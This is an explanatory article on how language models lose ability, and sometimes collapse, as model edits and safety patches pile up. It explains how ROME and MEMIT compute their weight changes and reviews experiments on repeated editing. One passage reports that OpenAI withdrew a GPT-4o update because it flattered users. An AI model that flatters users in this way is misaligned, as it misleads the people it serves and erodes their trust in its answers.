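# Model degradation from accumulating many sequential edits and patches

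## How a deployed model is changed, and what technical debt means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers continue to change these models after release, because a fact has gone out of date, someone has found a prompt that elicits dangerous instructions, or the law requires that certain content be removed from the model's answers. Each change may be small and work exactly as intended, but experiments since 2022 have shown that a long series of them can weaken abilities that none of the changes concerned. In some cases the model stops producing coherent text at all. Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for a related problem, in which quick repairs accumulate and make later repairs harder. Whether repeated safety fixes have a similar effect on a language model is an open question. Most of the strongest evidence comes from a rather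 different task, correcting single facts in small models whose weights anyone can download.

### Weights, layers and training

The model is a neural network, made of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers, where each layer transforms the output of the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the strength of the connection between two units a weight. Each weight is a number. The models in the best-known editing experiments have between 1.5 and 20 billion weights, stored in rectangular tables, or matrices, with several matrices to a layer. The model has no separate list of facts. It uses the same weights to answer a question about a Turkish university and to complete a line of computer code, so a change made for one purpose can disturb another.

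Developers set a model's weights by training. A training algorithm runs an example through the network, measures the prediction's error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues text competently but does not yet reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens desirable outputs and weakens undesirable ones. At any point, developers can save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can later return to that exact state.

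The public usually uses a system that includes more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters on inputs and outputs. A company can therefore correct its product's behaviour without changing any model's weights.

### Four ways to correct a released model

A developer can change a deployed model by editing selected weights, training the model further, adding something outside the weights, or going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the post-training.

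A model edit is a small, computed change to the weights that aims to alter one fact or behaviour and nothing else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one matrix in a middle layer. ROME takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor to insert a fact into GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts together. Other methods train a second neural network to output the weight change. All these methods are attractive because retraining a large model to correct one sentence would be far too expensive.

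Further training continues from the released model with new examples. It may change every weight or only those in chosen layers. LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original matrices and trains small additional ones beside them. Many unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it no longer reproduces specified content, use further training. The plain procedure has no mechanism for confining its effect to the target. When Meng and colleagues trained one layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on a single false fact, the model then failed nearly 90% of test prompts about neighbouring subjects, compared with 17% for the unedited model. Limiting how far each weight could move reduced the failures to about 21%, but the model then often failed to produce the new fact when the prompt was reworded.

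The simplest addition outside the weights is a prompt, a written instruction that precedes the user's text. A memory is more elaborate. The SERAC system, for example, stores each correction and uses a classifier to detect whether an incoming question falls under one of them. It sends matching questions to a separate model, and the original model answers the rest. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) calls such methods external memorization, a category that also includes methods that store new knowledge in additional trainable parameters.

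A learned prefix is between a prompt and further training. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained 50 artificial tokens, which are rows of numbers that take the positions of words at the start of the input. They first fitted the prefix to the answers of a safer reference model, then refined it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, keeping the original model's weights frozen throughout. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix adds 0.003% more parameters. A vendor could send it to customers between major releases, and a customer could restore the original model by deleting it. The prefix is a safety patch, meaning a targeted change after release to correct one kind of harmful behaviour, but safety patches can also use any of the other methods.

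A correction can change unrelated answers even when it leaves the weights alone. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, compared methods on GPT-J by inserting false facts and then asking unrelated questions. About 99% of the unrelated answers stayed the same with SERAC and about 94% with ROME, but only 36% did with a method that puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt. The damage from the prompt method lasts only as long as the prompt, which is the property that matters when corrections follow one another.

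Repeating the post-training is the most expensive of the four, and large companies appear to do it routinely. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching the model the previous May. Each involved new post-training, which the company described as starting from a pre-trained base model. Taken literally, this means that an update replaces the previous post-training instead of building on it, but the description is general and does not establish which checkpoint each of the five updates started from. Companies also combine routes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the company withdrew one GPT-4o update after it turned out to flatter users, and announced changes to both the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before a conversation.

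### Why the starting point matters

Damage can pile up in the weights only if each change begins from the already changed model. Let $W_0$ stand for a weight matrix at release and $\Delta_i$ for the change that the *i*-th correction makes to it. If every correction starts from the model that the last one left behind, then after *n* corrections the matrix is

$$W_n = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_n$$

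Any unwanted side effect of $\Delta_1$ is still in the weights when the developer computes $\Delta_2$, and it stays there unless a later change happens to cancel it. Researchers often track the drift with the weight norm, a single number that measures the overall size of a matrix. The developer can instead return to $W_0$ and train once with all *n* corrections among the examples. This produces $W_0 + \Delta$, a single change with no side effects left over from discarded versions. Contradictory requirements or a faulty reward signal will still do harm through the training data, but the developer can look for them there, and the next restart removes their effects on the weights.

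Yao and colleagues point out that the usual test of an editing method makes one edit, measures the result, and undoes the edit before making the next. Even ten thousand such tests don't show how a model behaves after ten thousand accumulated edits. When they kept the edits in place, ROME worked well up to ten edits but had deteriorated by a hundred, while SERAC and another method that freezes the original weights stayed generally stable. They attribute the decline to the model's growing distance from its original state.

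Sequential editing means applying edits one after another, each to the model left by the last. Batch editing means computing one weight change that satisfies many edits together. Experimenters often combine the two. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested several ways of putting 4,096 facts into the eight-billion-weight version of Llama-3, including a single batch, four successive batches of 1,024, and so on down to 4,096 separate edits. The single batch was the worst at getting the new facts in, even though no edits accumulate in that case. Larger batches disturbed neighbouring facts less, and batches of 1,024 gave the best overall balance. A large number of edits can therefore cause problems even when they are all applied at once, so an experiment on sequential editing has to separate the effect of the number of edits from the effect of applying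 them in sequence.

### What the tests measure

Meng and colleagues give the example of editing a model to state that Michael Jordan plays baseball. They first check whether the model now prefers "baseball" to "basketball" in the edited sentence, and then whether it does so when the question is reworded. They also ask what sport Kobe Bryant plays, because a careless edit may make the model say that every athlete plays baseball. Finally, they check longer passages of generated text for repetition, because an edited model that writes "baseball baseball baseball" has failed regardless of its other scores.

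The question about Bryant tests locality, which is how far an edit leaves answers to unrelated questions unchanged. The usual measure is the share of those answers that stay the same after the edit. Locality is easy to confuse with general ability, which is performance on tasks that have nothing to do with the edits. Benchmarks for general ability include MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, and GLUE, which tests language understanding. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) used four GLUE tasks with 200 test examples each, including judging whether a film review is favourable and whether a sentence is grammatical. A sample of that size will reveal a ruined model but can easily miss a loss of two or three percentage points.

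CounterFact is one of two collections that supply most of the facts researchers insert. Meng and colleagues built it for their work on ROME, and it has 21,919 records. Its new facts are deliberately false, so that a correct answer cannot come from pre-training. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings of the statement and ten prompts about other Ankara institutions, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, whose location should not change. This edit counts as a success if the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, even when some other word is more likely than both.

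ZsRE consists of question and answer pairs whose facts are true. Levy, Seo and colleagues created it in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) for extracting facts from text, and editing researchers later adopted it. A typical record asks what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned, and gives the answer 1958. Its locality test is weak because the unrelated question can come from anywhere in the collection (for the tank, it concerns an Australian strike), while an edit is most likely to damage closely related facts. Gupta and colleagues found a more serious defect. After successfully editing a fact in question form, they gave the model the start of a plain sentence to complete, and the new fact did not appear in about 70% of cases. They used CounterFact for their own experiments.

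ZsRE and CounterFact are both still in use. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) tests batches of up to 500 ZsRE facts, and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits two models, with seven and eight billion weights, using CounterFact in 500 successive steps of ten facts. Using the same collections makes results comparable over the years, but it also limits the kinds of change they cover. A record in either set concerns one named thing and has one short answer, while a safety patch has to change behaviour across an unlimited range of requests. Damage from one kind of change is a reason to look for damage from the other, but does not establish that it occurs.

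### Technical debt and three questions about repeated fixes

Technical debt is the extra work that quick fixes create by making later changes harder. For example, an online shop's program might charge the wrong sales tax in one region. Reorganising how the program looks up tax rates would fix this properly but take a week, so a programmer instead spends ten minutes adding an exception to the checkout page. Customers now pay the right amount, but the refund page and the invoice need the same exception. When the rate changes a year later, someone must find every copy. If they miss one, the old fault returns. Engineers call this a regression, a term that also covers a later change breaking something that used to work.

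For language models the comparison breaks up into three questions, and Gupta and colleagues built their experiments around measures that correspond to them.

To find out whether earlier fixes survive, an experimenter has to ask the model about the first facts again after inserting the hundredth or the thousandth. Gupta and colleagues did this after every ten edits. For a safety patch, the equivalent is to repeat the old attacks after each new patch.

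Evidence on whether general ability survives editing must distinguish gradual forgetting from collapse. Gradual forgetting is the slow loss of earlier edits and general ability as edits accumulate. Collapse is the loss of nearly all useful function, including the ability to produce coherent text, and a single edit that causes it is called a disabling edit. (Elsewhere, "model collapse" refers to the effect of training models on text generated by other models.) A developer who runs benchmarks regularly has some chance of noticing gradual forgetting in time, but a disabling edit may come directly after a series of satisfactory results.

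A model has technical debt in the strict sense only if new fixes become harder to make as edits accumulate. This can be measured by plotting the success rate of the newest edit against the number of edits before it. Loss of general ability is a separate kind of damage, since a model can lose some ability and still be as easy to correct as it was at first, or become harder to correct while still scoring well on every benchmark.

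## How ROME and MEMIT write a change into the weights

Many experiments on long sequences of edits use ROME, MEMIT or a method derived from them. Both methods make the same assumption about where a model stores its facts, and both compute an edit by solving a linear algebra problem that has a direct solution. The algebra also implies that edits will interfere with one another, which an example with only two weights can show.

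### The feed-forward layer as a store

The models in these experiments are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. Every layer adds something to that list. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output to the list. In GPT-2 XL, the list has 1,600 numbers, and the result between the two matrices has 6,400.

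*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared this arrangement to a memory with one cell for each intermediate number. On this view, a cell becomes active when the text matches some pattern, and the second matrix holds numbers for each cell that favour the tokens likely to come next. For ROME, Meng and colleagues kept the vocabulary of keys and values but treated all 6,400 intermediate numbers together as one key, $k$, and the second matrix, $W$, as a store that maps it to a value, $v = Wk$. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key is the pattern of intermediate numbers at the end of the name. The layer then adds the value to the list, and if the account is right, later layers use it to produce "Seattle".

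The idea of a matrix as a memory dates from 1972. A matrix can hold many pairs of keys and values, but once there are more pairs than numbers in a key, it can generally reproduce them only approximately. Meng and colleagues assume that pre-training has already found the best approximation, which simplifies the algebra. The account as a whole is still a model of the layer, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as "one interpretation".

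### An edit, step by step

An edit begins with the choice of a layer. Meng and colleagues chose it with a procedure they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts that it could complete correctly and recorded its internal signals. The correct next token had an average probability of 27.0%. They then ran the same prompts with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability to 8.5%. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original signals at one place in the network. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of about ten neighbouring middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the attention outputs at that token raised it by only 1.6 points.

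ROME therefore edits a middle layer, number 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and takes its key from the last token of the subject. Trial edits at other layers and tokens worked less well. ROME uses the last token even for subjects that don't fit the average pattern, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the signals at "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than those at "Electric".

To compute the key, ROME runs the model on text that ends with the subject and records the intermediate numbers in the chosen layer. These vary with the preceding text, so ROME averages them over 20 short random openings. The key represents only the subject, so an edit to the Space Needle's city and an edit to its architect would have the same key, and the layer can produce only one value for it. Sequential tests can easily miss this problem. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, ensured that no subject was repeated in their study of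 forgetting. Someone who maintains facts about real companies would have to edit the same subjects repeatedly.

ROME searches for the value $v$ using gradient descent, the method of small corrective steps that also underlies training, but applies it to the layer's output instead of the weights. In at most 20 steps, it looks for a $v$ that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with, for example, "Paris". It also penalises changes to the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The penalty does not always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model generated a sample in which Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

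No weight has changed up to this point. The last step is to find a new matrix that maps $k$ to $v$.

### The update in ROME

ROME replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}, \qquad C = K_0 K_0^T$$

Here $Wk$ is the layer's current output for the subject, and $v - Wk$ is the gap between that output and the desired one. The columns of $K_0$ are keys whose outputs should stay the same. Multiplying $K_0$ by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, marked by the $T$) gives $C$, which summarises how strongly those keys use each direction, meaning each combination of the 6,400 numbers. The inverse $C^{-1}$ reverses this weighting, and so steers the change towards directions that those keys use little. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that $W'k$ equals $v$ exactly.

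The change is a column of 1,600 numbers multiplied by a row of 6,400, which is why the method is called rank-one. These 8,000 numbers describe the whole change, but their product generally alters all of the matrix's roughly ten million entries. The edit is "local" only in the sense that its effect on other keys should be small.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, state the problem that this formula solves. Among all matrices that satisfy $W'k = v$, ROME picks the one with the smallest value of

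$$\lVert W'K_0 - WK_0 \rVert^2$$

This is the sum of the squared changes in output over all the keys in $K_0$. They call the two requirements memorization and preservation.

The formula protects only what $K_0$ covers, and $K_0$ is a sample because nobody has a list of the keys that pre-training stored. Meng and colleagues collected 100,000 keys by running Wikipedia articles through the model, using every token and not only the names of subjects. The formula therefore gives most protection to signals that are common in encyclopaedia text. An edit can badly disturb an ability that depends on signals rare in such text while barely increasing the sum.

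Any edit changes the output for at least one of the sampled keys, because $C$ has an inverse only if the keys in $K_0$ span all 6,400 dimensions, and no change to $W$ can then leave all their outputs the same. ROME minimizes the total change in these outputs but cannot make it zero. The effect appears after a single edit. Across 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, each made to a fresh copy of the model, the share of correct preferences on prompts about neighbouring subjects fell from 83.0% to 78.9%.

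ROME estimates $C$ once, from the original model, so the keys of earlier edits do not appear in it and get no special protection when a new edit is made. The preservation term also compares $W'$ with the matrix as it stood just before the new edit, so if earlier edits have already damaged some outputs, the formula preserves the damaged outputs.

The method also handles only a narrow kind of correction. Meng and colleagues note that ROME stores a fact in one direction only, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. Their MEMIT paper lists spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematics, linguistic knowledge and procedures as outside its scope. A safety patch usually has no single named subject to supply a key, so neither formula applies to it without further assumptions.

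### Many edits at once, over several layers

MEMIT solves a softer version of the same problem for a whole batch:

$$W' = W + (V - WK)\,K^T\,(\lambda C + K K^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are now the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of $V$ are the values they should have. ROME fits its new fact exactly. MEMIT instead minimises a weighted sum of two errors, the squared misfit of the new facts and the squared change in the layer's outputs for the old keys, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the old keys. Here $C$ is an average over the sample instead of a sum, so a $\lambda$ of 15,000, the setting for GPT-J, gives the old contents of the layer the same weight as 15,000 typical keys. When Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the model kept more of its original behaviour but learned the new facts less reliably. The overall score was highest at a $\lambda$ of around 10,000.

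MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be safer. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. For each new fact, it first finds the signal that layer 8 should output, limiting the change to three quarters of the original signal's size. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change. This alters the input to every later layer, so MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. Layer 5 then supplies a quarter of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

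MEMIT made two changes to ROME at once, spreading edits over several layers and replacing the exact constraint with a soft one, so the methods look more different than they are. Gupta and colleagues tested the changes separately. When each method made single edits to one layer, using 1,000 CounterFact facts, both had a combined score of 92.34 on GPT-J, although the version of ROME was a stabilised one. The choice between an exact and a soft constraint hardly matters for a single edit. In batches, MEMIT restricted to one layer handled up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7B. Beyond those sizes, spreading the edits over several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2.

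Because MEMIT spreads each edit across several layers, its edits can interfere with each other in another way. An edit to layer 3 changes the keys that layers 4 to 8 compute, including those under which earlier edits stored their values. A ROME edit cannot change the keys at its own layer, because they depend only on earlier parts of the network.

### A worked example with two edits

Suppose that a key has two numbers and a value has one, so that $W$ is a row of two weights. Let $C$ be the identity matrix $I$, which means that the sampled keys use both directions equally and independently. The ROME update shrinks to

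$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^T}{k^T k}$$

The weight matrix starts as $W = (0, 0)$. Edit 1 should map the key $(1, 0)$ to 1. The current output for that key is 0, which is 1 too low, so the edit changes the matrix to $(1, 0)$.

Edit 2 should map the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ to 0. The output for this key was already 0 before edit 1, so it would have needed no edit. Edit 1 raised it to 0.6, so the gap is $-0.6$. The denominator is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and the change is $-0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.36, -0.48)$, which gives $W = (0.64, -0.48)$. The key now maps to 0, as intended, but the output for edit 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The output for the key $(0, 1)$, which belongs to neither edit, has moved from 0 to $-0.48$.

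A developer who notices the damage might simply repeat edit 1. This restores its output to 1, but raises the output for edit 2 from 0 to about 0.22. Repeating the two edits in turn brings the matrix gradually closer to $(1, -0.75)$, the only matrix that satisfies both. The developer could have found it directly by solving for both edits together. Gupta and colleagues give a general formula for this, under the name EMMET:

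$$W' = W + (V - WK)\,(K^T C^{-1} K)^{-1} K^T C^{-1}$$

The joint solution keeps both edits, but it moves the unrelated key to $-0.75$, further than the sequential edits did. MEMIT's formula enforces the edits only approximately. With a small $\lambda$ it comes close to the exact joint solution, and with a larger one it disturbs the unrelated key less but applies edit 1 only partly.

| Procedure | $W$ | Output for edit 1 (wanted: 1) | Output for edit 2 (wanted: 0) | Output for the unrelated key (wanted: 0) |
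|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Edit 1, then edit 2 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Edit 1, edit 2, edit 1 again | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.22 | −0.48 |
| Both together, exactly | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Both together, MEMIT with λ = 0.1 | (0.87, −0.56) | 0.87 | 0.07 | −0.56 |
| Both together, MEMIT with λ = 1 | (0.45, −0.13) | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.13 |

The weight norm does not indicate the damage here. It is lower after the sequence that damaged an edit (0.8) than after the joint solution that kept both edits (1.25).

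The trouble comes from the overlap between the keys. When ROME edits key $k$, the output for any other key $q$ changes by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k^T C^{-1} q}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The damage is thus the size of the correction multiplied by the overlap of $q$ with $k$, measured using $C^{-1}$. Edit 2 would have left edit 1 intact if it had used the key $(0, 1)$, which has no overlap with $(1, 0)$. A different $C$ distributes the damage differently. If the sampled keys use the first direction more, and $C$ gives it four times the weight of the second, the sequence ends at about $(0.88, -0.66)$, which damages edit 1 less and the unrelated key more.

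Solving for all the edits together can greatly change the output for an unrelated key when two edited keys are nearly the same but need different values. If edit 2's key is changed to $(0.99, 0.14)$, the exact joint solution sends the unrelated key to about $-7$. Gupta and colleagues had the same difficulty in real models. The matrix $K^T C^{-1} K$ was often so close to having no inverse that numerical errors became large, and they had to add 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. This stabilises the calculation, but the new facts no longer fit quite exactly.

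A real key has thousands of numbers instead of two, which leaves far more room for keys that barely overlap. But related subjects tend to have similar keys, which is why CounterFact's neighbouring subjects make a demanding test. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reports overlap in language models generally, which it calls superposition. The amount of overlap determines how much continued editing disturbs original knowledge and earlier edits. The measured values centre on zero with heavy tails, so most pairs interfere little and a few interfere a great deal. A long series of edits can therefore go well for some time before two of them interfere badly.

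### Sequential edits in the 2022 MEMIT paper

Meng and colleagues ran the first large test when they introduced MEMIT. They inserted between 1 and 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, after removing any that contradicted each other. ROME, applied one fact at a time, did well up to 10 edits, but its performance was declining by the 32nd, which agrees with the later result of Yao and colleagues.

After 10,000 edits, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 50.2% of cases, or 50.4% when the question was reworded. It gave the right preference for neighbouring subjects 50.2% of the time. Random guessing would produce about the same scores. The generated text had almost nothing to do with its subject any more, and its score for similarity to reference articles fell from 29.4 to 3.3. It did not look especially repetitive, scoring 589.6 on a measure of variety, against 622.4 for the original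 model.

After ROME edited 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J, the model answered 21.0% of questions about those facts correctly, down from 26.4% before editing. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

| GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits | New answer preferred | Same, reworded question | Neighbouring facts correct | Variety of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622.4 |
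| ROME, one at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 589.6 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, all at once | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 293.9 |
| MEMIT, all at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 619.9 |

MEMIT performed far better than the other methods, although it too lost about ten percentage points on neighbouring facts. A single joint change can also ruin a model. Fine-tuning inserted nearly every fact this way, but the model could no longer write usable text. Fine-tuning still beat ROME on ZsRE, and Meng and colleagues suggest that this was because it applied its objective only once.

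MEMIT computed one update for all 10,000 facts, while ROME computed 10,000 updates in succession, so comparing their results cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of editing sequentially. MEMIT's good result therefore does not show that a model would survive 10,000 separate MEMIT edits. Gupta and colleagues later applied both methods sequentially and found that new edits kept affecting other stored facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran MEMIT both ways on an eight-billion-weight Llama-3 model, and the batch of 10,000 edits held up but the sequence failed. Later methods such as AlphaEdit, which restricts the directions an edit may use, and batch-equivalent editing, which reproduces the batch solution one edit at a time, try to make sequential editing work as well as batch editing.

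## Experiments that keep editing until the model fails

In 2024, four research groups published experiments in which they edited models repeatedly and measured abilities unrelated to the edits. Gupta and colleagues followed two models closely through long series of edits, while the other groups covered more methods, models and benchmarks in less detail. All four groups used models released between 2019 and 2023, none larger than 13 billion weights. Newer editing methods can make far more edits before the model fails, so the edit counts below are historical results, not limits on editing in general.

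### Gradual loss followed by a break

Gupta and colleagues drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and used each sample to edit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J sequentially, one fact at a time. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the success rate began to fall after about 100 edits in one sample and after about 1,000 in another.

While new edits still succeeded, the model was already making more and more mistakes about neighbouring subjects and losing a slowly growing share of the facts inserted earlier. No subject occurred twice, so the losses most likely came from overlapping keys, as in the two-weight example, rather than from contradictory edits.

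General ability declined too. Every few edits, Gupta and colleagues tested the model on four GLUE tasks: classifying film reviews, judging grammar, recognising paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The scores sank gradually, and in one GPT-J sample they had fallen a long way before new edits began to fail. Then the model broke abruptly, which in ROME happens after a single disabling edit. Scores on all four tasks dropped to zero, the model lost nearly all the earlier edits, and new edits stopped working. Given the start of a sentence about the language people use in Kentucky, GPT-J wrote "Finnish" over and over.

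The distance between the edited matrix and the original also grew slowly and then jumped. Gupta and colleagues explain that a network's layers develop together in training, so each layer depends on a certain kind of signal from the one before. If edits move one layer far enough while the rest stay fixed, the later layers can no longer use its output. Jumps in distance coincided with jumps in forgetting, which fits this explanation but does not prove that distance is the cause, because the size of a change alone does not determine the damage.

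### How fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT failed

Gupta and colleagues tested two other methods on the same samples. One fine-tuned only the layer that ROME edits, with a limit on how far each weight could move (without the limit, the model deteriorated immediately). This method inserted new facts as reliably as ROME and never caused an abrupt break, but the model retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time, and its general ability declined gradually. A method that never causes an abrupt break can therefore still be unsafe to repeat.

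The other method, MEND, which uses a second trained network to compute the weight changes, failed much sooner. Before the hundredth edit, the model in every sample had lost all previous edits and scored zero on the GLUE tasks.

MEMIT lasted longest. Gupta and colleagues applied it one fact at a time and extended the GPT-J series to 2,000 facts. Some edits failed even at the start, but the model forgot only about a third as many earlier facts as with ROME. GPT-J broke down after roughly 1,400 edits and GPT-2 XL after roughly 4,000. Unlike the breakdown with ROME, this one depended on the earlier edits. GPT-J kept its GLUE scores until it broke down, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before that point, so a model can lose one skill while it can still be edited and perform other tasks.

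### Whether the model becomes harder to edit

Gupta and colleagues write in their summary that a model "continually becomes less editable" as edits accumulate, which would be technical debt in the strict sense. But in their ROME results, the success rate of new edits stayed close to 100% until the model broke down, so a developer who checked only whether the latest edit had worked would have had no warning. The precision of the edits did decline before then, because each one disturbed neighbouring facts a little more.

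Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, measured the success of new edits separately from the retention of old ones. They inserted 100 ZsRE facts into Llama-2-7B and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks covering professional knowledge, common sense, mathematics, reasoning, code and reading in several languages.

| Llama-2-7B after 100 edits | Success of new edits | Edits still present | Average of eight benchmarks (unedited: 32.7) |
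|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.3% | 52.3% | 18.3 |
| MEMIT | 87.7% | 0.07% | 3.1 |
| MEND | 13.6% | 0% | 3.2 |

The scores for new edits look like running averages over the whole series. MEND's score fell from 67.2% after 20 edits to 13.6% after 100, about what one would expect if hardly any edits succeeded after the twentieth. MEMIT's score barely changed between 20 and 100 edits, although by the end the model scored zero on most benchmarks and had lost almost every fact. MEMIT was therefore still inserting new facts, but the model lost them almost immediately.

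In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, models lost the ability to accept edits at about the same time as their other abilities. In those of Lin and colleagues, models could still accept edits after losing their general ability, probably because the search for a value that produces the new answer can succeed even when the model can do little else. Neither study found the pattern common in software, where each repair takes a little more work than the last but the product keeps running.

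### Which methods lasted for dozens of edits and which for thousands

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the widest comparison, in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* They edited the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, as well as GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They took the edits from CounterFact and tested the models on MMLU, BBH (hard reasoning problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and CommonsenseQA.

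Their comparison included three methods that Gupta and colleagues had not tested. KN looks for individual units associated with a fact and changes their weights. PMET belongs to the same family as MEMIT. GRACE stores its edits outside the weights.

| MMLU score of Llama-2-7B (unedited: 45.9%) | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
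| GRACE | 42.7% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 45.7% | 27.0% | 0.1% | not given | not given |
| MEMIT | 45.7% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that most of the methods can make only a few dozen edits without harm. PMET and MEND made 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B with almost no change in any of the four scores. But PMET reduced Mistral-7B to zero on all four tests within 20 edits, and GPT-2 XL within 50. In a further run, Li and colleagues made 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, after which the models returned an empty string or random characters to any input. They call this the "muting effect".

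The result for MEND conflicts with the two studies in which MEND ruined models within 100 edits. Li and colleagues measured general ability, not whether the edits had worked, so an editor that barely changes the model would get a perfect score. MEND also depends on a network trained beforehand, so different versions may behave differently. Either could explain the conflict, but nobody has confirmed which, and the 1,000-edit figure is weak evidence that MEND can be used that many times.

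KN's failure is better established. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editors on GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2. Their eight tasks included dialogue, summarising conversations and finding names in text, which the other studies left out. A single KN edit, changing less than 1% of the parameters, brought scores on all eight tasks close to zero. With ROME, scores fluctuated from edit to edit but trended downward.

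Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the edited matrix had changed. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries differed from their original values by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits the share was 73%. They interpret this as overfitting, in which the change captures accidental features of the inserted fact along with the fact itself. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of entries in each weight change that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero.

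With RECT, edits kept more than 94% of their effectiveness, and the model was better at summarising and answering questions than after ordinary edits. More than half of the entries in an edit therefore contributed little to its effectiveness, and some of the harm was avoidable. RECT did not solve the problem for sentiment analysis, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether it works for longer series of edits.

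### Model size and instruction tuning

Li and colleagues' results on the Pythia models give poor support to their conclusion that larger models tolerate editing better. If that conclusion were true, results on small models would exaggerate the danger for the models that companies deploy. After ten ROME edits, the two smallest models scored 0% on MMLU, the two middle-sized ones scored 25.5% and 22.7%, and the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights scored 1.9% and 2.6%. The unedited models scored between 24% and 28% on this test, where guessing gives 25%, so they had hardly any knowledge to lose, and a score near zero mostly indicates that the model no longer produced usable answers.

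MEMIT left the scores of Pythia models of every size almost unchanged after 100 edits. However, the scores listed for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models match to four decimal places throughout, which suggests a copying error.

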